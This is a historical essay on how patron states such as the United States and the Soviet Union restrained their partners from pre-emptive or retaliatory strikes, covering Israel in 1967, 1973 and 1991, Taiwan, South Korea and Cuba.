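Johnson had ample warning. On 30 May, in its *Intelligence memorandum on the Arab-Israeli dispute* (1967), the CIA noted that Israel could attack with little or no notice. On 2 June Helms told Johnson that Amit thought the Israeli government would decide within days to strike (CIA, 1967). Israel had called both Amit and its ambassador home, and had just made Moshe Dayan, who favoured war, its defence minister. Amit asked for no American troops, but he wanted the arms already on order, diplomatic support, and help in keeping the Soviet Union out.

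Johnson answered with a letter to Eshkol on 3 June. In the text reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, he repeated the warning he had given Eban and added that he could not imagine Israel choosing to go alone. He offered nothing new on the strait beyond a promise to pursue the matter vigorously with the other maritime nations. The editors' notes to the *Letter From President Johnson to Prime Minister Eshkol* show that his adviser Walt Rostow had sent it for signature that afternoon, commenting that it might be urgent to "put this letter on record soon". Rostow seems to have been thinking at least partly about how the record would later look.

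The Israeli cabinet approved the attack on 4 June. The next morning Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and by evening they had done the same to Jordan's and Syria's. Amit had forecast a victory in three to four weeks, but it took six days. Israel first reported that Egypt had opened fire. When Johnson asked Rusk who had started the fighting, Rusk could only guess that it was Israel.

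The evidence only loosely fits the usual description of Israel's attack as pre-emptive. Amit told Helms that Nasser would not attack on the ground for the moment, although an air strike on Dimona or the airfields was very possible. He also told Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, that Israel and the United States had no differences over the intelligence, according to New Politics. Menachem Begin, who joined the cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian forces in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had had a choice. The Israelis had good reason to fear Egypt, as Operation Dawn shows. But in the first days of June, the daily cost of waiting and the prospect of a stronger Arab coalition seem to have concerned them more than an imminent attack.

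### What colour was the light?

The Office of the Historian looked for evidence that Johnson had given Israel a green light and found none. Its editor thought the Israelis must have concluded that nobody would reopen the strait for them, and may well have concluded that Johnson would not be greatly upset if they acted.

William Quandt, who later worked in Nixon's White House and wrote the memorandum on Meir's assurances in October 1973, asked in a 1992 article what colour of light Johnson had given Israel. He concluded that it changed from red in late May, when Israel held back, to yellow by early June. Johnson never gave permission, but he no longer tried very hard to prevent an attack, and the Israelis took that as a sign that they could go ahead. Amit's memory of his meeting with McNamara supports this. He recalled saying that he would go home and recommend war, and McNamara did not tell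 him not to.

Hagai Tsoref, in *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War*, goes slightly further and writes that Eshkol went to war only after receiving "hesitating consent" from Washington. That view is hard to reconcile with the letter of 3 June, in which Johnson had not softened the warning at all. Quandt's account fits the letter better, because a partner considers what will happen to it if it disobeys as well as what its patron wants, and by 3 June Johnson had attached no particular consequence to disobedience.

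The United States did little to punish Israel for striking first. It stopped military shipments to both sides while the fighting lasted. Afterwards, Johnson chose not to press Israel to give up the territory it had captured, although Eisenhower had done so after the Suez crisis.

### The morning of 6 October 1973

In 1973 Israel still held that territory, and Egypt and Syria wanted it back. Their armies massed on Israel's borders in early October. Israeli military intelligence considered war unlikely until Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian who spied for Mossad, warned that the attack would come on the evening of 6 October. Documents from the Israel State Archives (2014) and minutes quoted by Kipnis and Shalom give the sequence of events that day, when Israeli time was six hours ahead of Washington's.

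| Israel | Washington | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 03:50 | 21:50 (5 October) | Golda Meir's military secretary telephones her with Marwan's warning |
| 05:40 | 23:40 (5 October) | The chief of staff, David Elazar, asks Dayan for a pre-emptive strike, and Dayan refuses |
| 08:05 | 02:05 | Elazar puts his case to Meir, and Dayan argues against it |
| 10:15 | 04:15 | Meir promises the American ambassador, Kenneth Keating, that Israel will not strike first |
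| About 12:00 | About 06:00 | An aide wakes Henry Kissinger in New York with news of the coming war |
| Between 12:00 and 14:00 | Between 06:00 and 08:00 | Kissinger warns the Israeli embassy against a pre-emptive strike |
| 14:00 | 08:00 | Egypt and Syria attack |

Elazar told Meir that a strike would save many lives. He said the air force could destroy Syria's aircraft by noon, then attack the Syrian anti-aircraft missiles so that Israeli pilots could fly freely against the Syrian army when it advanced. Dayan said that Israel could not strike first, even by five minutes. Elazar also wanted to call up far more reserves than the two divisions and the air force that Dayan thought sufficient.

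Meir, who had no military experience, sided with Elazar on the reserves and with Dayan on the strike. She formally put off the decision on the strike, but the archivists judge that she had already made up her mind. She expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support within days. She also remembered Kissinger's advice to two successive Israeli ambassadors, Yitzhak Rabin and Simcha Dinitz, that Israel must never be in a position where others could accuse it of starting the war.

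When Kissinger heard of Meir's promise to Keating, he made it harder to break by passing it on to the Soviets and the Egyptians. He then telephoned Mordechai Shalev, who was running the Israeli embassy in Dinitz's absence, to say that the United States had now given a commitment on Israel's behalf. If Israel had attacked after that, it would have broken the assurance the United States had given.

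### Did Washington stop Israel?

On 23 October 1973 Kissinger told his staff that stories of the United States preventing an Israeli attack were "total nonsense", since nobody in Washington had believed that a war was coming. The historian Zaki Shalom shows in *US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger on the Yom Kippur War* that this is at best half true. Kissinger told President Nixon on 6 October that he had warned Shalev against pre-emption. Meir told her ministers the same day that "we got an order from the Americans" not to strike. On 7 October Yigal Allon, her deputy, reminded the cabinet how much the Americans had wanted Israel not to strike first.

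The times in the table show that Kissinger's warning that day cannot have caused Israel to hold back. Dayan had refused the strike before six in the morning and Meir had given her promise by a quarter past ten, while Kissinger was asleep. He woke at about the time Elazar's aircraft would have been taking off. Meir's remark about an American order is also weaker evidence than it seems. She had decided without consulting her full cabinet, the justice minister later protested about it, and an order from Washington was a convenient explanation.

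Israel made its own decision to hold back in 1973, but mostly with the United States in mind. Yigal Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, argues that this thinking went back years. When Meir visited Washington in December 1971, Nixon and Kissinger secretly agreed with her to keep supplying Israel with Phantom and Skyhawk aircraft and to let the State Department's peace plan lapse. In December 1972, according to a dispatch from Rabin, Kissinger again warned Israel against striking first. By May 1973 Elazar was telling Meir and Dayan that his plans assumed the enemy would start the war. Kipnis concludes that Meir had committed to Kissinger long before October that Israel would not strike first, and that the army followed this rule without knowing where it came from.

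The documents that Kipnis quotes show that the Americans gave this advice repeatedly and that Israel took it into account in its planning. They are weaker evidence that Meir had made a binding promise. Tsoref, in a 2022 book with Meir Boimfeld, rejects the claim that there was a prior understanding, though he accepts elsewhere that Kissinger pressed Israel not to strike. The disagreement matters more for Meir's reputation than for the question of restraint, because a partner that expects to lose its arms supply if it strikes first will hold back whether or not it has promised to.

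Kipnis also argues that Meir and Dayan held back partly to keep the United States from pushing for talks, a motive that had little to do with obedience. In March 1973 Kissinger had proposed talks in which Israel would recognise Egypt's sovereignty over Sinai and keep troops at key points there for years. Meir flatly refused. Kipnis believes that she feared these talks more than war, and that she and Dayan avoided visible preparations because a crisis would have given Kissinger a reason to push his plan.

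Israel's new borders also mattered. Meir told her ministers that a strike tempted her, but that this was not 1967. According to Tsoref, she and Dayan thought the world had forgiven Israel for attacking first in 1967 because it was small and threatened, but would not forgive it again now that the whole of Sinai lay between its cities and the Egyptian army. Sinai also made an Egyptian first strike easier to survive. As foreign minister, Meir had led Israel's diplomatic fight after the Suez war, and had seen Israel have to give up territory it took without American consent.

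I think the American connection was still decisive, and the best evidence is what Meir said when she regretted her choice.

On the afternoon of 7 October 1973, with Syrian tanks close to the Jordan bridges, Golda Meir said that if Israel were ever in such a position again, it would have to "ignore the world and let the army start". She did not mention borders or express doubt that a pre-emptive strike would have worked.

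### What holding back cost, and what it bought

Dinitz told a shocked Kissinger that by 9 October Israel had lost 49 of its 250 combat aircraft and about 500 of its 1,800 tanks, according to *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. The war killed 2,200 Israeli soldiers and wounded 5,600. Burr puts the Arab dead at 8,500.

Nobody knows how many of those Israelis a first strike would have saved. Elazar expected it to save many, while Kissinger said it would not have changed the outcome. The fighting on 7 October gives Kissinger's view some support. Israeli aircraft attacked Egyptian airfields and the troops crossing the Suez Canal, but suffered heavy losses and did little damage. Egypt had learned from 1967 and kept its aircraft in concrete shelters, and its Soviet SA-6 missiles could bring down Israel's best aircraft. Even the United States had no effective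 countermeasure to the SA-6. Elazar's plan for 6 October, however, was to strike Syria, where an attack may have had better prospects.

Israel's late call-up of reserves probably did more harm than its decision not to launch a pre-emptive air strike. Israel waited for certainty before mobilising, so its forces on the Golan Heights were thin when the main Syrian attack came. Most accounts blame the intelligence service for the delay. If Kipnis is right that Meir and Dayan also kept mobilisation low for political reasons, restraint caused some of the harm too.

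In exchange for waiting, Meir wanted to show that Israel was the victim, but even that was difficult. Egypt claimed that Israeli ships had attacked first. In Washington, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger did not know that Kissinger had asked Israel to wait, and he wondered aloud whether the reports of an Arab attack were a cover story. He said that if the Israelis had not started it, it would be the first time in 20 years.

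Dinitz told Kissinger on 7 October that Israel's restraint put the United States under a moral obligation to help. Kissinger praised the decision, but the weapons came slowly. American officials expected Israel to win within days and did not want to anger the Arab states needlessly. Kissinger at first insisted that Israel collect its supplies in its own airliners, and Schlesinger insisted that it paint over their markings. Israel's airline had eight suitable aircraft, and American charter companies refused to fly into a war zone. A Soviet airlift to Egypt and Syria was under way by 10 October, but the American military airlift did not begin until 14 October, eight days after Meir's promise. By then Kissinger was arguing that the United States could not let Soviet weapons defeat a country it had armed, an argument that would have applied equally if Israel had struck first.

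### Comparing the three decisions

| Decision | Patron's warning time | Patron's offer | First-move advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt cancels, 27 May 1967 | About two days from Israel's alarm | No known new offer | Uncertain, and smaller once the secret was out |
| Israel strikes, 5 June 1967 | At least three days from Amit's warning | A naval force that never assembled | Very large |
| Israel holds back, 6 October 1973 | Under two hours from Meir's talk with Keating to the earliest strike | Arms and diplomatic support if Israel did not start the war | Perhaps substantial against Syria, small against Egypt |

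Restraint failed only in June 1967, the case in which the patron had the most warning. Johnson knew on 2 June that Israel was likely to strike, but he only repeated what he had already told the Israelis. Although Washington had almost no time to act in 1973, it did not need any because the Israelis had known for years that Kissinger would oppose a pre-emptive strike.

The first-move advantage fits the outcomes better. Israel struck in 1967, when a surprise attack could win the war in a morning, and held back in 1973, when it could not. But this cannot explain why Israel waited on 28 May 1967 and attacked a week later. The advantage had not grown in that week, Amit thought it had shrunk, and Johnson's warning had not changed. By then, however, the naval plan was making no progress, reservists had missed another week of work, Jordan had joined Egypt in a defence pact, and Dayan had entered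 the cabinet. Of these, Johnson could have done most about the naval plan.

Israel had also come to depend more on American weapons between the two wars. In 1967 it fought mostly with French arms, so the United States could not have grounded its air force by threatening to withhold support. By 1973 American Phantoms and Skyhawks made up most of Israel's ground-attack force, and only the United States could replace them.

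## How did patrons hold back Taiwan, South Korea, Cuba and, in 1991, Israel?

By 1973 the United States could have grounded much of Israel's air force by refusing it spare parts, though it never had to. Other patrons controlled more of what their partners needed for an attack, including landing ships, fuel and nuclear warheads. In 1991 the United States withheld a set of radio codes from Israel.

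Most of these partners were not trying to pre-empt anything.

| Partner | What it wanted to do | Type of force |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1954–62 | Land or drop troops on the Chinese mainland | Attack to regain territory |
| South Korea, 1953–54 | March north and reunify Korea | Attack to gain territory |
| South Korea, 1968 and 2010 | Hit North Korea after a commando raid and a shelling | Retaliation |
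| South Korea today | Destroy North Korean missiles before they leave the ground | Pre-emption |
| Cuba, 1962 | Have the Soviet Union launch its nuclear weapons first if the United States invaded Cuba | Pre-emption by the patron |
| Israel, 1991 | Attack missile launchers in Iraq | Possible pre-emption, then retaliation |

A government that wants territory or revenge can usually wait without risking its survival, so these cases may make restraint look easier than it would be with a partner that expects an imminent attack.

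### Taiwan and the joint veto

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan. It kept the nearby Pescadores and some small islands close to the mainland, and promised to return and overthrow the Communists. When it proposed a defence treaty with the United States in December 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to protect Taiwan without letting Chiang start a war that Americans would have to fight.

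Dulles put the commitment to defend Taiwan and the limits on Chiang in separate documents. The treaty of 2 December 1954 covered attacks on Taiwan and the Pescadores, but not on the offshore islands. Eight days later the governments exchanged notes, which appear in the U.S. Senate's *Mutual Defense Treaty with the Republic of China* (1955). Under the notes, any use of force from Nationalist territory would be "a matter of joint agreement", except for emergency action that was clearly self-defence. Chiang also agreed not to move forces that the two countries had built up together off Taiwan and the Pescadores if that would substantially weaken the islands' defence. This made it harder for him to mass troops on the offshore islands, the obvious starting point for an invasion of the mainland.

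Dulles (1954), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President*, assured Eisenhower that the terms would not let the Nationalists "involve us in a war with Communist China". The memorandum supports Pressman's view that states sometimes form alliances to restrain the new ally, although Dulles was just as pleased to have made the American interest in Taiwan plain to Beijing. He also took care to protect Chiang's dignity. In a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China*, Dulles (1954) pointed out that the draft note was reciprocal throughout, so on paper the United States also needed Chiang's consent to use force from Taiwan.

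In August 1958 Communist artillery began shelling the offshore island of Quemoy, and that October Dulles flew to Taipei to get a public promise from Chiang. Dulles's drafting papers, described in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, included West Germany's 1954 pledge never to use force to reunify the country. The Nationalists rejected Dulles's versions of one paragraph of the communiqué and largely wrote the final one themselves. The published text said that the principal means of regaining the mainland would be Nationalist political ideals and not force, so Chiang could still argue that force might play a smaller part, for instance in support of an uprising. The Harvard Crimson's *Dulles, Chiang Agree Not to Use Force Against China Mainland* (1958) reported the communiqué as a renunciation of force, which was more than Chiang had conceded.

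### How Kennedy avoided saying no

In 1962 Chiang thought an uprising in mainland China might be near. Mao's Great Leap Forward had caused a famine, and Chiang, who was in his seventies, talked of attacking within months. *Containment and Engagement* (Turner, 2008) describes the plan he took to the Americans. Five teams of 200 men would parachute into southern China, overpower village militias and set off a general revolt. Chiang asked for five C-130 transport aircraft, some logistical help and Washington's "tacit agreement".

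Dean Rusk, by then secretary of state, called the plan "nonsense" at a White House meeting on 31 March. Nobody disagreed or proposed telling Chiang so. Officials feared that a flat refusal might drive him to attack alone. Kennedy also worried that Chiang's American supporters would accuse him of losing a chance to free China.

Kennedy's officials therefore attached conditions that would take months to meet. They would prepare several C-123s, smaller aircraft that could carry only one of the five teams, and train the crews in the United States for six months. The aircraft would go to Taiwan only if both governments agreed that the operation was feasible. Meanwhile Chiang could send in teams of 20 men to find out whether the mainland was as close to revolt as he believed. He had rejected similar drops in 1961 as too small to be useful.

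The 1954 notes gave the Americans a legal basis for all this. In the March *Draft Message From President Kennedy to the Assistant Secretary of State*, Kennedy (1962) told Averell Harriman, who was about to see Chiang, to repeat that the notes still applied. Harriman could cite the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba as a warning against acting on hope, and should say that "solid evidence is more interesting to us than eloquently expressed hopes". Washington also held up some aid and export licences after Chiang raised military spending.

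In August, Harriman's *Message From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs* (1962) told the new ambassador, Alan Kirk, to refuse Chiang's request for landing ships and bombers, but only "under present circumstances". Only two C-123s should go to Taiwan, because more might raise Chiang's hopes and alarm Beijing. Harriman saw no urgent need for the intelligence that small airdrops might bring back, and valued the drops mainly for "anticipating, containing and diverting" pressure for something bigger. He also doubted a report that Chiang might resign and lead a revolutionary movement, which would have freed Chiang from his government's promises. Harriman suspected that this was a way of getting American support.

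Some American officials thought the delays were dangerous. Turner reports that Edward Rice, a China specialist at the State Department, warned that Chiang might take polite silence for consent and draw the United States in through a series of small concessions. Others wanted the United States to refuse publicly.

Beijing could not tell that Washington was stalling Chiang Kai-shek over his plans to invade the mainland. In June 1962 China moved about seven divisions to the coast opposite Taiwan, and American intelligence thought five more might follow. Most of Kennedy's advisers concluded that Beijing feared an invasion. Chiang had been promising one, senior Americans kept visiting him, and Kennedy had just appointed a new ambassador to Taiwan, Admiral Kirk, who had commanded naval forces at the Normandy landings. Kennedy had chosen Kirk partly because he could tell Chiang, as one military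 man to another, why a landing would fail.

Washington then gave Moscow and Beijing the plain answer it had not given Chiang. On 22 June Harriman invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to his house and told him that the United States would not support an attack "under existing circumstances" and that Kirk's experience of amphibious warfare had nothing to do with his appointment, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Washington had no diplomatic relations with Beijing, but their ambassadors in Warsaw held regular talks. On 23 June the American ambassador there gave his Chinese counterpart, Wang Bingnan, the same assurance and added that Chiang was obliged not to attack without American consent. Four days later Kennedy told a reporter who asked about the 1954 exchange that it "still governs", according to the transcript published by The American Presidency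 Project.

This assurance was more likely to work than the one Kissinger passed on in October 1973, because fear seems to have prompted Beijing's troop movements. The assurance also weakened Chiang. Newspapers soon reported what the Americans had said in Warsaw, and he tried and failed to get Washington to deny it. By the middle of 1963 his planners had turned from large landings to small raids and political warfare.

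But Beijing's army divisions may have restrained Chiang as much as Kennedy did, since they had removed any hope of surprise. Chiang may also have been partly bluffing. In 1963 his foreign minister told an American diplomat that the talk of a counter-attack was largely meant to keep up morale.

The 20-man teams began landing in October 1962, and Communist forces wiped out every one. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) records Wang's complaint in Warsaw in August 1963 that China had destroyed six commando groups in June alone, and that American behaviour hardly matched the assurance he had received. Turner cites a CIA report that a Chinese official was privately unconcerned because of the understanding reached in Warsaw. The raids may have helped Washington to manage Chiang, and their failure gave it another argument against a larger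 attack, but the men on those teams were killed or captured.

### Who commanded South Korea's army

Washington had already tried denying South Korea the means to attack. In 1949 and early 1950 it withheld tanks and combat aircraft from President Syngman Rhee, partly because it feared he would invade the North. When North Korea invaded instead, in June 1950, the South had no tanks to defend itself with. Weapons that a partner could use to attack may also be ones it needs for defence.

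In July 1950 President Rhee gave the American-led UN Command operational control of his forces, which is the authority to direct them in the field. In June 1953, with an armistice near, he still wanted to fight on and reunify Korea. On his orders, South Korean guards who were supposed to be under American command released about 27,000 North Korean prisoners, breaking terms that the two sides had just agreed.

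Eisenhower gave Rhee a defence treaty, economic aid and support for an army of 20 divisions. In return, Rhee agreed not to obstruct the armistice, though he never signed it. He kept threatening to march north, but the Americans controlled his army's operations and supplies, and they rationed its fuel and ammunition so that it could hold its positions but not sustain a long advance.

In the Agreed Minute of 17 November 1954, South Korea agreed to leave its forces under UN Command for as long as that command was responsible for its defence. In return, the United States promised up to $700 million in aid for the 1955 fiscal year and backed a South Korean force of 720,000. The two countries' defence treaty came into force the same day. The aid was expensive if its only purpose was restraint, since South Korea could not have advanced far on its own, but Washington also needed South Korean divisions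 to hold the armistice line.

Rhee understood the value of being hard to predict. When Vice-President Richard Nixon visited Seoul in November 1953, Rhee privately promised not to act without telling Eisenhower first. But Nixon later recalled Rhee's warning that the United States would lose one of its best bargaining points once the Communists were certain that it controlled him. The United States mostly kept the enemy guessing about Rhee, which may have helped deter North Korea. But in 1962, after uncertainty about Chiang had led China to move divisions to the coast, the United States told Beijing plainly that it would not support an attack by him.

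### Retaliation in 1968 and 2010

On 21 January 1968, 31 North Korean commandos got within a kilometre of the Blue House, the presidential residence in Seoul, on a mission to kill President Park Chung-hee. Two days later North Korea captured an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*. Park wanted to retaliate. He was also furious that the Americans were negotiating their sailors' release without South Korea.

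President Johnson was facing a major Communist offensive in Vietnam and did not want another war. In February he sent Cyrus Vance, a former deputy defence secretary, to tell Park that the United States would not support retaliation. Vance also offered $100 million in extra military aid, and the two governments agreed to hold annual meetings of their defence ministers. Park held back. He had some leverage, because nearly 50,000 South Korean soldiers were fighting alongside the Americans in Vietnam.

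American command of the army made a full-scale attack very difficult but did little to stop small operations. A patron can stop divisions by withholding fuel, but it may not even hear about a small secret unit. Vance learned that South Korean units had already been raiding across the border. That April, two months after his visit, South Korea's air force set up a secret unit of 31 men on an island to kill the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung. The unit never went north. The government lost interest as relations improved, and in 1971 the surviving recruits mutinied.

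By 2010 the Americans had less formal control, because South Korea had taken back peacetime command of its forces in 1994. On 23 November 2010 North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, writes in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that the Americans thought South Korea's original plans for retaliation, which used aircraft as well as artillery, were "disproportionately aggressive". He, President Obama, the secretary of state and the top American military officer spent days on the telephone to their South Korean counterparts. In the end, Gates says, South Korea only returned fire at the batteries that had shelled the island.

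South Korean marines began returning fire within 15 minutes, before the American telephone calls could have had an effect. If Gates is right, the Americans must have prevented a second, larger response. But Gates was a participant who believed the calls mattered, and Seoul had its own reasons to fear a wider war.

South Korea afterwards gave its front-line commanders more freedom to hit back hard. In 2013 Seoul and Washington signed a joint plan for responding to North Korean provocations. The plan gave Seoul a clearer promise of American help and involved American officers in planning the response before the next crisis.

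### Kill Chain and the loss of American control

South Korea now has an openly pre-emptive doctrine. Under Kill Chain, which it announced in the early 2010s, its forces would look for signs that North Korea was about to launch a nuclear or missile attack and destroy the launchers first. South Korea originally aimed to hit the launchers within 30 minutes of detecting a threat, including about three minutes to decide. The system also has missile defences and a plan for massive retaliation, including strikes on the North's leaders.

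North Korea has a similar policy. A law of September 2022 allows it to use nuclear weapons first if it judges that an attack on its leaders or nuclear forces is imminent. Both sides therefore plan to strike on warning, and each may read the other's preparations as the start of an attack. Schelling's reciprocal fear would be most dangerous in this situation, and a patron would have only minutes to intervene.

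The United States once directly limited South Korea's means of striking the North. Under an understanding reached in 1979, South Korea kept its ballistic missiles to a range of 180 kilometres, too short to cover most of the North. Washington relaxed the limits in stages as the North's arsenal grew, and dropped them in May 2021. South Korea also long relied on American satellites to find targets, but in November 2025 it launched the fifth of its own military reconnaissance satellites. Its case shows how a patron can lose technical control through a series of decisions that each made sense as defence.

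An American general still holds wartime command as head of the allies' Combined Forces Command. The two governments first set its transfer to South Korea for 2012 and have repeatedly postponed it. Since 2014 the transfer has depended on South Korean capabilities and regional security, with three stages of assessment. In November 2025 the defence ministers agreed to seek certification of the second stage, full operational capability, in 2026. President Lee Jae-myung wants to complete the transfer before his term ends in 2030. A South Korean general would then lead the combined command with an American deputy.

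The transfer of wartime command might matter less for a first strike than it seems to. The American general takes command only when both governments agree to raise the alert level. A South Korean president who ordered a Kill Chain strike before that point would be using South Korean missiles under South Korean command. Washington could still object, and Seoul would have to consider how it would manage without American help in any war that followed. But the United States no longer has a means of restraint as simple as its control of the fuel supply in 1954.

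### Cuba and the Soviet warheads

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded their removal. On 26 October Fidel Castro wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he expected an American attack within one to three days. If the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he argued, the Soviet Union should end the danger for good by striking before the United States could launch its nuclear weapons.

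Khrushchev answered on 30 October that Castro had proposed a first strike that would have started a thermonuclear war, in which Cuba would have been among the first places destroyed. Castro protested that he had meant a strike only in response to an invasion. Khrushchev's argument came too late to restrain Castro, since Khrushchev had already agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. Castro had learned of that agreement from the news.

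Castro could not start a nuclear war because Soviet troops held the warheads, and Moscow had forbidden them to fire without its permission. But this safeguard depended on the obedience of officers who were far from Moscow and expected an invasion. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval. Castro could also make the crisis worse with conventional weapons, and that same day Cuban gunners fired at low-flying American aircraft on his orders.

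Khrushchev also offered Castro protection through Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba. Castro had little faith in the promise and was enraged that nobody had consulted him. He complicated the settlement by refusing to let inspectors into Cuba. Khrushchev's deputy Anastas Mikoyan spent more than three weeks in Havana trying to calm him.

About 100 smaller nuclear warheads, for short-range rockets, cruise missiles and bombers, were still in Cuba. Washington did not know about them, so the deal with Kennedy did not require Moscow to remove them. Soviet commanders had considered training Cubans to use the weapons, but after weeks with Castro, Mikoyan decided against it. On 22 November he told Castro that Soviet law prohibited the transfer of nuclear weapons. No such law existed, but citing it let Moscow refuse without telling Castro that it did not trust him. The warheads left by ship in early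 December.

### Israel under missile attack

In January 1991 the United States was about to drive Iraq out of Kuwait with a coalition that included several Arab states. Saddam Hussein had threatened to attack Israel, apparently hoping that an Israeli response would split the coalition. Four days before the bombing of Iraq began, the American envoys Lawrence Eagleburger and Paul Wolfowitz arrived in Israel to argue against a pre-emptive attack, as Moshe Arens, then Israel's defence minister, recalls in The Jerusalem Post's *27 years since the Gulf War*.

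Israel did not pre-empt. Iraq then fired 39 Scud ballistic missiles at it over five and a half weeks, and the argument turned to retaliation. Arens counts only six that landed in populated areas, and one death, though the toll is higher if it includes people who died of shock. On 22 January a missile got past the defences around Tel Aviv, wounding at least 70 people and damaging at least 20 apartment buildings, and three others died of heart attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Day in the Gulf* (1991). According to the Wilson Center, the Israeli government twice considered its own operation but gave way to American pressure both times.

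The Americans made an Israeli raid dangerous by refusing to share the codes that identified friendly aircraft. Military aircraft carry a device that answers an electronic challenge with a coded reply. Without the current codes, coalition fighter pilots might have mistaken Israeli aircraft for Iraqi ones. The Washington Institute describes this as part of a wider refusal to "deconflict", meaning to arrange for the two air forces to operate safely in the same area.

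Washington withheld the codes but agreed to clear an air corridor for an Israeli raid if later missiles caused serious casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel Lacked U.S. Codes to Protect Its Jets*. It was unclear how many casualties would count as serious or who would decide. Washington agreed only after an American supporter of Israel complained to Senator Arlen Specter, who contacted the White House. A partner with friends in the patron's legislature can sometimes bypass the patron's military. Even so, Israel did not launch a raid after the attack of 22 January.

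In exchange for restraint, the United States sent Patriot air-defence missiles with American crews, promised that coalition forces would deal with the Scuds, and kept senior envoys in close contact with the Israeli government. It also pledged several hundred million dollars in extra aid. On 21 January Israel's finance minister, Yitzhak Modai, told Eagleburger that Israel would need $13 billion after the war, according to MERIP's *Bush Locks Horns with Shamir* (1991). Of this, $3 billion was compensation and $10 billion was loan guarantees to help settle Soviet Jewish immigrants. Despite Israel's restraint, President Bush asked Congress that September to delay the guarantees in a dispute over Israeli settlements.

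The coalition's hunt for the Scuds achieved less than Israel had hoped. The US Air Force's survey of the war found no confirmed case of aircraft destroying a mobile launcher, although Iraq fired fewer missiles as the campaign went on. Avihu Bin-Nun, who had commanded Israel's air force, later claimed that the Americans had not tried to prevent the attacks. JTA's *U.S. and Israel Denounce General Who Decried U.S. Role in Gulf War* reports that Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, joined the Pentagon in rejecting the charge. But Shamir had expected the war to remove Saddam Hussein, and he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Shamir Tells of Shock That Bush Left Hussein in Power* that he and his ministers "almost fell off our chairs" when Bush stopped short of that.

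American pressure may not fully explain Israel's restraint. *Israel and the Conflict* reports that Israeli civilians overwhelmingly supported the policy of not retaliating, so Shamir was not defying his voters to please Washington. It is also uncertain whether retaliation would have broken the coalition. Mosaic's *Israel Agreed Not to Retaliate During the Persian Gulf War* (2018) reports that Arens came to doubt it after information emerged about a meeting between the US secretary of state and the Saudi king. The Americans could still have sincerely feared a break, and Israel had to deal with an administration that acted on that fear.

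### Control of the means, and something to do instead

Physical control depends less than a patron's other tools on whether the partner believes a threat. Chiang might have doubted that Washington would abandon Taiwan, but he could see that he had too few landing ships for an invasion. A patron can also withhold equipment without making the refusal sound final or insulting, as Harriman did by citing "present circumstances" and Mikoyan did by citing a law that did not exist.

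This control worked better when the operation was large and few others could supply it. An army crossing more than 100 kilometres of sea needs ships that are hard to buy or hide, while a few dozen commandos need very little. Israel's air force could have flown without the codes at greater risk, so withholding them made a raid less attractive but not impossible. South Korea needed American permission less as it developed missiles and satellites. A patron that supplied AI to a partner might lose control in the same way.

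Patrons also gave their partners another way to meet the danger, or at least something else to do. These substitutes did not have to work very well. The 20-man drops never started a revolt, and the Scud hunt may not have destroyed a launcher, but both showed the partner's leaders that somebody was acting. In 1991 American aircraft were over western Iraq within days of the first Scuds, whereas in 1967 the ships that Johnson had offered to send through the Strait of Tiran never assembled.

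A patron's visible effort to help may satisfy a government under pressure to retaliate for one death and many broken windows, but a government that expects to lose its air force within hours will want to know whether the help offered in place of a first strike can prevent that loss. If Iraq had put chemical warheads on its missiles, as many Israelis feared, Patriots that let some through would probably not have been enough to hold Israel back.

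## Did the United States stop Israeli strikes on rivals' nuclear programmes between 1981 and 2012?

Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Between 2008 and 2012 it prepared to bomb Iran's nuclear sites but did not. When a rival was building a reactor or enriching uranium, the United States asked Israel to let the danger grow for months or years and trust that somebody would deal with it. This was a longer wait than in 1991, when it asked Israel to endure a few weeks of missile fire without retaliating.

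### Why a weapons programme is harder than a border crisis

A border crisis may pass in days, but a partner that waits may lose its chance to strike a rival's weapons programme. The rival may soon finish the programme, bury it or spread it over many sites, and the partner may doubt that it could survive the rival's bomb.

In a hypothetical example, a partner sees a 30 per cent chance that a rival's bomb would one day cause it a loss of 100. A strike now would halve that risk, a benefit of 15, but would bring losses and retaliation worth 5. The net gain is 10, so the patron needs a penalty of at least 10 to prevent the strike. By next year the rival will have moved its equipment under a mountain, and a strike would cut the risk only from 30 to 27 per cent. That benefit of 3 is less than the 5 the partner would lose by striking, so it has to strike now or give up the option.

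Suppose, though, that the patron has better bombs and could still halve the risk next year. If the partner thinks the patron will do so with probability q, waiting is worth 15q, and the partner will wait even without a penalty for striking if q is at least two-thirds. But if the partner values its survival at 1,000 instead of 100, striking now is worth 145 and waiting is worth 150q, so it has to be about 97 per cent sure that the patron will act.

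### How often states attack nuclear programmes

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every known case since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, though their statistical analysis ends in 2000. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks on states without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of Iran's Bushehr power station in the 1980s. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel. Fuhrmann and Kreps leave out American missile attacks on Iraqi sites in 1993 and 1998, presumably because they see them as a continuation of the Gulf War.

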